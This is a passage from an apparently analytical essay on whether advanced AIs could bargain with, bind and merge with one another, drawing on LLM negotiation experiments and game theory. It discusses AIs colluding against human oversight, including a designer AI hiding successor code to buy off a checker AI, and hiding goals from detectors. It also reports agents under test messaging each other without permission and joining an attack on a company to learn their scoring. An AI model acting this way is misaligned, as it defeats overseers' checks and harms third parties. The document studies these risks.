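The high rate of agreement does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that each trader uses its private information as profitably as possible. As a seller, o3 gave up on average more than half of its remaining potential gain each time it lowered its price. Buyers that expected this would wait for a lower price, and sellers would then have a reason to hold firm. Agreement might therefore become less common if the models adapted to each other.

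The models also missed different sales from those the best procedure misses. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about a tenth of the worthwhile sales even when its maximum price was in the top fifth, where the possible gains were usually large. A strategic procedure would complete nearly all of those sales.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models to bargain. Imitating sample negotiations roughly doubled the share of the gains these models won, but they completed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 reversed the drop in deals but lost some of the extra gains. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to how they rewarded the models, and o3 bargained hard while still closing many deals. Even so, a developer that trains its AI to win better terms may make agreement less likely.

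### Bargaining when only one side has a secret

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models bargain over a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand for its product would be high or low, and the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. A deal was always worthwhile, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply. They instead compared the models with an equilibrium in which rational agents always agree within two rounds.

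In the main experiment, each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The models agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and achieved 95.4 per cent of the possible gains before accounting for delay. But they took an average of three rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Because each round reduced the value of a deal, they kept only 66 per cent of the possible gains after accounting for delay, compared with 96 per cent in equilibrium.

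The most capable models achieved 98.9 per cent of the available gains, before accounting for delay, and the least capable achieved 91 per cent. The least capable models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the most capable never did. However, the most capable models took the longest to agree.

In another experiment, Liang and Xu removed free-form messages and let the models exchange only numbers. Efficiency and reliability followed much the same pattern, but the division of the gains changed. When GPT-5-mini bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 per cent. Messages that neither side could check had therefore affected how the gains were divided, and they could do the same in a negotiation over a successor's weights.

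None of these experiments tests whether AIs would choose to prove what they know. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a bargaining experiment that hides both sides' values, reveals them to one side, or reveals them to both. This can isolate the effect of information on a deal, but the experimenter supplies the true values, so the agents don't have to decide whether to disclose their own values or find a way to prove them.

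### Do copies of one model act as one?

Two copies of a model can bargain as rivals if their instructions give them opposing interests. When o3 bargained with itself in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, the seller took 68 per cent of the gains. In Liang and Xu's, the buyer took an average of 70 per cent when Alibaba's Qwen models bargained with their own copies, but 40 per cent with OpenAI's models. Both sides' outside options were zero in that experiment, so better alternatives cannot explain the difference. The terms of a merger might likewise depend partly on bargaining habits the AIs picked up in training.

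More capable models did not always get a larger share of the gains. Qwen's most capable model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to leading models from other companies. Liang and Xu contrast this with Project Deal, in which Anthropic's Claude models traded employees' real belongings and the more capable models got better prices.

Agents with similar tasks have more reason to work together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. It reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Agents most often joined to learn how the test scored them. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious, but Greenblatt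 doesn't give a general reason why the other 500 or so stayed out.

One unreleased OpenAI model produced most of the activity. The agents did not have to divide a prize, prove a private value or give up control of their resources, so their cooperation is weak evidence that AIs could merge. Even with similar training and an open communication channel, about four in ten agents did not join the attack.

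## Would more advanced AI remove these obstacles?

Greater intelligence might help two AIs merge directly, or help them build the technologies and institutions that would let them merge. The table lists these two effects separately for each assumption behind the two obstacles.

| Assumption | What greater intelligence alone would change | What could remove the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot prove their private information | Each may guess the other's type better | Signed records, trusted inspectors, or tools that read an AI's goals from its network |
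| Any agent may refuse to take part | Nothing | A binding agreement made before the agents learn their types, or an authority that can compel them |
| Nobody subsidises the deal | Nothing | An outsider willing to pay |
| Agents cannot make binding promises | They could write better contracts, but not enforce them | Courts, or a jointly guarded machine that holds both agents' assets |
| Neither agent can tell whether the code it sees is the code that runs | They may catch clumsy fakes | Secure attestation, or building the successor together |

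Greater intelligence alone does little to remove these obstacles, because the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem already assumes perfect reasoners. Being able to prove private information and make binding promises matters most. Agents that can do both can reach efficient deals without a subsidy, even if each is free to refuse.

Better but imperfect predictions can even do harm. Take the merger in which each agent's outside option is equally likely to be 20 or 60. A 35–65 split gives neither agent a reason to lie, and every worthwhile merger goes ahead. Now suppose each agent can predict the other's outside option with 90 per cent accuracy, and each knows the other's prediction. If both predict 20, an agent whose outside option is 20 (a 20-type) expects 48.5 units from honesty and 60.5 from claiming 60. No other rule would let every worthwhile merger go ahead, because the chance that each agent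 is a 20-type is now above two thirds. Even under the best rule available, the agents lose about a fifth of the mergers between a 20-type and a 60-type. Perfect prediction would solve the problem, but an agent that gains by bluffing has a reason to make itself hard to predict.

### The case that AIs will merge easily

The "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" is the optimistic view that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with each other (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, credit the term to the researcher Allan Dafoe.

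Dai's main argument for something like this is that AI designers, or evolution among AIs, are likely to produce far more kinds of mind than biological evolution did. Some of those minds should be much better at coordinating than humans, and designers and competition will both favour them because coordination is a large advantage. The argument does not depend on any particular method of merging.

One objection is that evolution also favors organisms that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with a mechanism that makes it mutual. That is a good answer if such a mechanism exists, but competition would also favor an AI that could fake its cooperation.

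Dai also thinks enforcing deals is usually a bigger problem for humans than agreeing on them. Large companies lose a lot to shirking, monitoring and political infighting, because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. Academics can enforce a rule that rewards published papers, but not one that rewards work on the most important problems. If enforcement is the main difficulty, AIs that could enforce their agreements would coordinate far more easily than people do. But Dai's examples also involve private information. An employer can't see how hard each employee is trying, which is largely why it can't enforce a ban on shirking.

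Others who expect AIs to merge divide every conflict into bargaining over terms and enforcing them, and claim only that enforcement is easy for AIs. Once the terms are settled, the AIs can inspect each other's code or hand everything to a successor. They still think bargaining is hard, partly because nobody has found a clean way to distinguish it from extortion. Dai suggested that AIs able to look up their own utility functions could enter them into a formal bargaining rule. But the traders in the theorem already know their own values and still have a reason to misreport them.

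The strongest claim that more advanced AI would remove these obstacles comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. It says that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent", even if people try to play the agents off against each other. In Yudkowsky's example, people ask one AI to design microscopic machinery and a second AI to check the design. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. This works only if the checker can verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks no human-level mind could do. Alternatively, the designer could hide code in the machinery for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two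 AIs, in a form that a superhuman checker could recognise.

The hidden superintelligence is a successor in Dai's sense, although only one of the AIs builds it. Bargaining is also unusually easy in this example because both AIs are under human control and would get almost nothing without a deal. Each would therefore accept half without needing to know the other's outside option. Two AIs that already controlled large territories might each demand more than half, and neither could easily tell whether the other was bluffing.

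Yudkowsky does not think the AIs need similar goals, as long as their goals are not exact opposites. He also does not think each AI needs to know exactly which program the other is running, because it could reason about a range of possible programs. His claim therefore depends less on perfect inspection, but an estimate accurate enough for a small trade may be too rough for handing over everything.

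Recent statements of the optimistic view are more cautious. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. Forethought thinks that even near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to find good deals and hold each other to account. But it was unsure whether binding agreements for the period after AGI would be possible, and thought they would need much more powerful mechanisms. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, which is about deals between people and AIs, treats people's inability to make credible promises as a key bottleneck, though one that is easier to overcome than others seem to expect.

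### Doubts about readable goals and lasting promises

Many sceptics base their doubts on how developers build AIs today. If an AI's goals are spread through a neural network, it may have no utility function that anyone can extract and average with another AI's. One critic compared AIs reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans.

Dai replies that the AIs could merge without writing down their utility functions. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode these functions and train a successor to maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If some AIs' goals are too entangled to isolate, he expects other AIs, nearly as intelligent but with separable goals, to outcompete them by merging. This assumes that having separable goals does not make an AI much less capable, which nobody has shown. The proposal also doesn't address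 misreporting. Dai concedes that the AIs would probably have to look inside the networks to settle the weights.

An AI's ability to copy itself makes its promises harder to enforce. Humans have bodies, so someone who breaks a contract can't easily hide from the police. A program that can copy itself anywhere in the world may be able to cheat and disappear much more easily.

Reputation would give some protection to AIs that expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose A and B exchange plots repeatedly, and each stops cooperating for good if the other cheats. A gets 6 in every round if it keeps its word, or 9 once and 3 in every later round if it cheats. A does at least as well by keeping its word if there is always at least an even chance of another round, and the same is true for B. But a complete merger is the last deal the two will ever make, so once B has handed over everything, it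 has no way to punish A for cheating.

Leskelä adds that a good record is weak evidence when the stakes keep rising. Most agents would behave honestly while the stakes were low, whatever they planned to do later. In a competition to expand, agents also have fewer future dealings to protect as the stakes rise, because one agent may be able to eliminate the others.

The objection also applies to AIs that cooperate against people. *Why do they collude with each other rather than with some human group?*, an online exchange about AI takeover, includes the argument that an AI's promises to other AIs are less credible if it openly plans to break the law and lie to humans. The reply is that the AIs would try to arrange situations in which all of them have some bargaining power. Another participant asks why AIs would not bungle their deals with each other, and is told that developers will keep making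 them smarter until they stop bungling. That would fix the mistakes, but not the problem of promises that a smart agent has good reason to break.

A more radical criticism is that two AIs that want to remake the universe in different ways are in a zero-sum game, where anything one gains the other loses, so any alliance between them would end as soon as one could overpower the other. But both can lose by fighting, and each would rather toss a coin for the universe than have both destroyed. The warning about temporary alliances is better founded, because it describes a commitment problem, which a merger is meant to solve by leaving no separate allies to betray.

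Other critics accept that AIs will eventually coordinate better than people, but expect this to happen gradually. Some AIs would improve sooner than others, and power would visibly concentrate as groups of them learned to work together, so people could respond before the groups grew too strong. These critics think AIs might be only modestly better than humans at coordinating when people hand over control to them. Optimists reply that gradual improvement can still end with AIs that act as a single agent. Both claims can be true, because the critics are describing the AIs people will face before then.

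### Can deception keep up with detection?

Smarter AIs would be better at both telling lies and spotting them. Leskelä regards the relative difficulty of hiding and detecting intentions as a fundamental question, and the merger example shows how much can depend on the answer.

Suppose agent B would get 65 from merging with agent A and 60 without the merger, but must hand over its resources first and will get nothing if A cheats. B should go ahead only if it is at least 92 per cent sure that A is honest. If half of all agents in A's position would cheat, and B has a test that honest agents always pass, the test must catch at least eleven cheats in twelve. If it catches only four in five, B can be only 83 per cent sure that an agent that passes is honest. If both sides become a thousand times more capable but the test still catches four in five, B will still refuse.

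By contrast, if B's outside option is worth 20 and the offer is worth 50, B needs to be only 40 per cent sure, so it would merge without any test. Agents with little to lose could therefore start merging long before well-defended ones.

There are reasons to expect deception to keep up with detection. A has to hide only one flaw to succeed, while B has to search everywhere for it. Training can also make the search harder. *AGI Ruin* warns that when developers train an AI against a detector of bad intentions, they partly select for intentions it misses. The warning is about human developers, but it would also apply if A practised against a copy of B's test.

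Honest agents also have an advantage, since they want B's check to succeed. An honest A can simplify its design, keep complete records and let B choose the test. A dishonest A has to imitate all of this without exposing itself. If enough honest agents became easy to check, B could treat a refusal to be checked as a bad sign, much as silence counts against an agent when agents can prove their types. The outcome depends on whether it is easier to make an honest mind readable than to make a dishonest one look readable.

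### Causes of conflict that may remain

According to Clifton and his co-authors, capable AIs would fail to avoid conflict either because they do not regard it as costly or because they become able to fight before they become able to avoid fighting. Greater general intelligence would not rule out the second case, since the two abilities might arrive years apart.

Clifton and colleagues list what they believe are all the causes of conflict between rational agents, including private information and commitment problems. Agents that could disclose what they know and make binding commitments could avoid some of the resulting conflicts. But Clifton and colleagues identify two things that might prevent even advanced AIs from doing this.

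Strategic pressure may be an obstacle early on, when several AIs are gaining power quickly and adopting technologies that help them cooperate may be risky. For example, an AI that stops to make itself readable could fall behind or reveal a weakness. Fast growth also makes Fearon's problem of shifting power worse. Suppose A and B contest 100 units this year and 1,000 next year, and whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. A war costs each side 10 units. Each side has an even chance of winning this year, but A would have a 90% chance next year.

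If B attacks now, it expects 540 units. If it waits, A will accept no less than 890 next year, which leaves B at most 110, or 210 if A also gives B all of this year's 100 units. So B attacks, although both would prefer a binding agreement that gave each of them 550. A successor built this year with fixed weights would secure that agreement, but the agents would have to build and check it before the balance of power shifted, and rapid progress leaves them less time.

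The other barrier is that disclosure and commitment may take too much computing. Larger minds ease this problem in some ways and worsen it in others. In the simulation-based disclosure program, for example, each level of simulation takes more computing if the AIs are larger.

Miscoordination is a separate cause of conflict that better commitments alone cannot prevent, because even agents with no secrets can commit to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, expects that powerful AIs might make commitments by sending out subagents bound to instructions others can audit. It says this could help them cooperate, but warns that it could also worsen conflict caused by miscoordination.

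The last cause on the list is a preference for conflict, such as spite or a taste for risk. Suppose A and B each have a known outside option of 20 units, and merging gives them 100 to divide. If they care only about their own units, both will accept any split that gives each at least 20. But suppose each also loses 0.9 units of utility for every unit the other gets. Each then insists on at least 48.4 units, so they can agree only on splits that give each between 48.4 and 51.6. With so narrow a range, a small mistake about the other's outside option could prevent a merger. If each cared more about the other's losses than about its own gains, no merger would satisfy both.

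Less wasteful conflict has a similar effect. In Fearon's model, two sides can disagree about the odds of winning and still find a deal, provided their disagreement is smaller than the total amount fighting would waste. If fighting would waste 10 units for each side in a contest over 100, their estimates of the odds can differ by up to 20 percentage points. Advanced AIs might fight mostly by hacking and manoeuvring, with the loser surrendering quickly. If that wasted only 1 unit for each side, their estimates would have to agree to within 2 points. They would fail to reach a deal more often, but each failure would waste much less.

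Clifton and his co-authors tentatively concluded that two research topics are especially promising. The first is how AIs should bargain, so that AIs that follow their owners' intentions do not lock in catastrophic decisions. The second is where preferences for conflict come from. They thought even fairly crude changes to an AI's training might make it less spiteful, if developers made them early enough.

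### Poor commitments first, better ones later

Leskelä combines parts of both views and conjectures that early advanced AIs may be superhuman in most respects but still poor at making commitments, because training has left them messy and opaque. If they expected transparency to bring enough trade or some other advantage, they would have a reason to redesign themselves or their successors to be transparent. They could make strong commitments only after this redesign.

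The conjecture depends on whether AIs with readable minds can compete. Some interpretability researchers argue that many different models can perform a given task about equally well, so some of them are probably easy to understand. Leskelä doubts that this applies well to general intelligence, especially when AIs are competing and computing power is scarce. Even a compact design might not be easy to read, since there could be many ways to implement the same basic principles.

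Sending a simpler delegate to bargain would not entirely avoid the problem. If the delegate has to be intelligent enough to carry out a complicated deal, it may be nearly as opaque as the AI that sent it.

The rebuilding might also come too late. Clifton et al. describe a scenario in which AIs lock in designs that cannot solve information and commitment problems. An AI that has already fought its rivals, or bound itself to an extreme demand, may have no use for a more transparent successor. Leskelä is somewhat more hopeful about the long run. If the AIs built an arbitrator to check their promises, they might need it only for an unstable early period, because most of the valuable agreements would be in place by the end of it.

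Progress would probably be uneven too. Leskelä expects some pairs of AIs to make commitments much more easily than others, depending on their designs, histories and locations. Two AIs that share many components might merge even if neither could trust a third. Better coordination within groups would not guarantee peace between groups. European powers, for example, divided up much of Africa among themselves but went on fighting each other.

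### What would settle the disagreement?

Optimists expect more intelligent AIs to develop whatever verification they need, because verification is valuable and clever agents will work out how to do it. Sceptics think verification is a contest against other clever agents, or that it depends on institutions no agent can create alone. The disagreement is partly empirical, and some of the evidence could arrive before any AI can merge.

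Researchers could hide a goal in one AI, ask an equally capable AI to find it, and repeat the test with each new generation. The searcher would have to work without help from the developer that planted the goal, because two rival AIs considering a merger would have no such help. If the share of hidden goals found kept rising towards 100 per cent, that would favour the optimists. A flat or falling share would favour the sceptics, even if each generation could easily find goals hidden in the previous one.

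Dai's competitive argument would look stronger if developers built AIs whose goals others could isolate and check, with little loss of performance. If the most capable systems stayed opaque while readable ones fell behind, Leskelä's later stage would look further away.

Bargaining experiments could show whether private information remains an obstacle for better reasoners. If AI agents trained against one another began to miss more worthwhile deals, greater skill would be making the obstacle worse. Greater skill would be removing it, as optimists expect, if the agents began to demand and supply proof and reach efficient terms.

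The most direct evidence would be an AI giving a rival something valuable when no court, owner or shared developer could make the rival keep its side of the deal. Cooperation between AIs that risk little, like the agents in the July 2026 attack, is compatible with either view. So are deals that rely on contracts between the companies that own the AIs, because the companies and courts provide the commitment.
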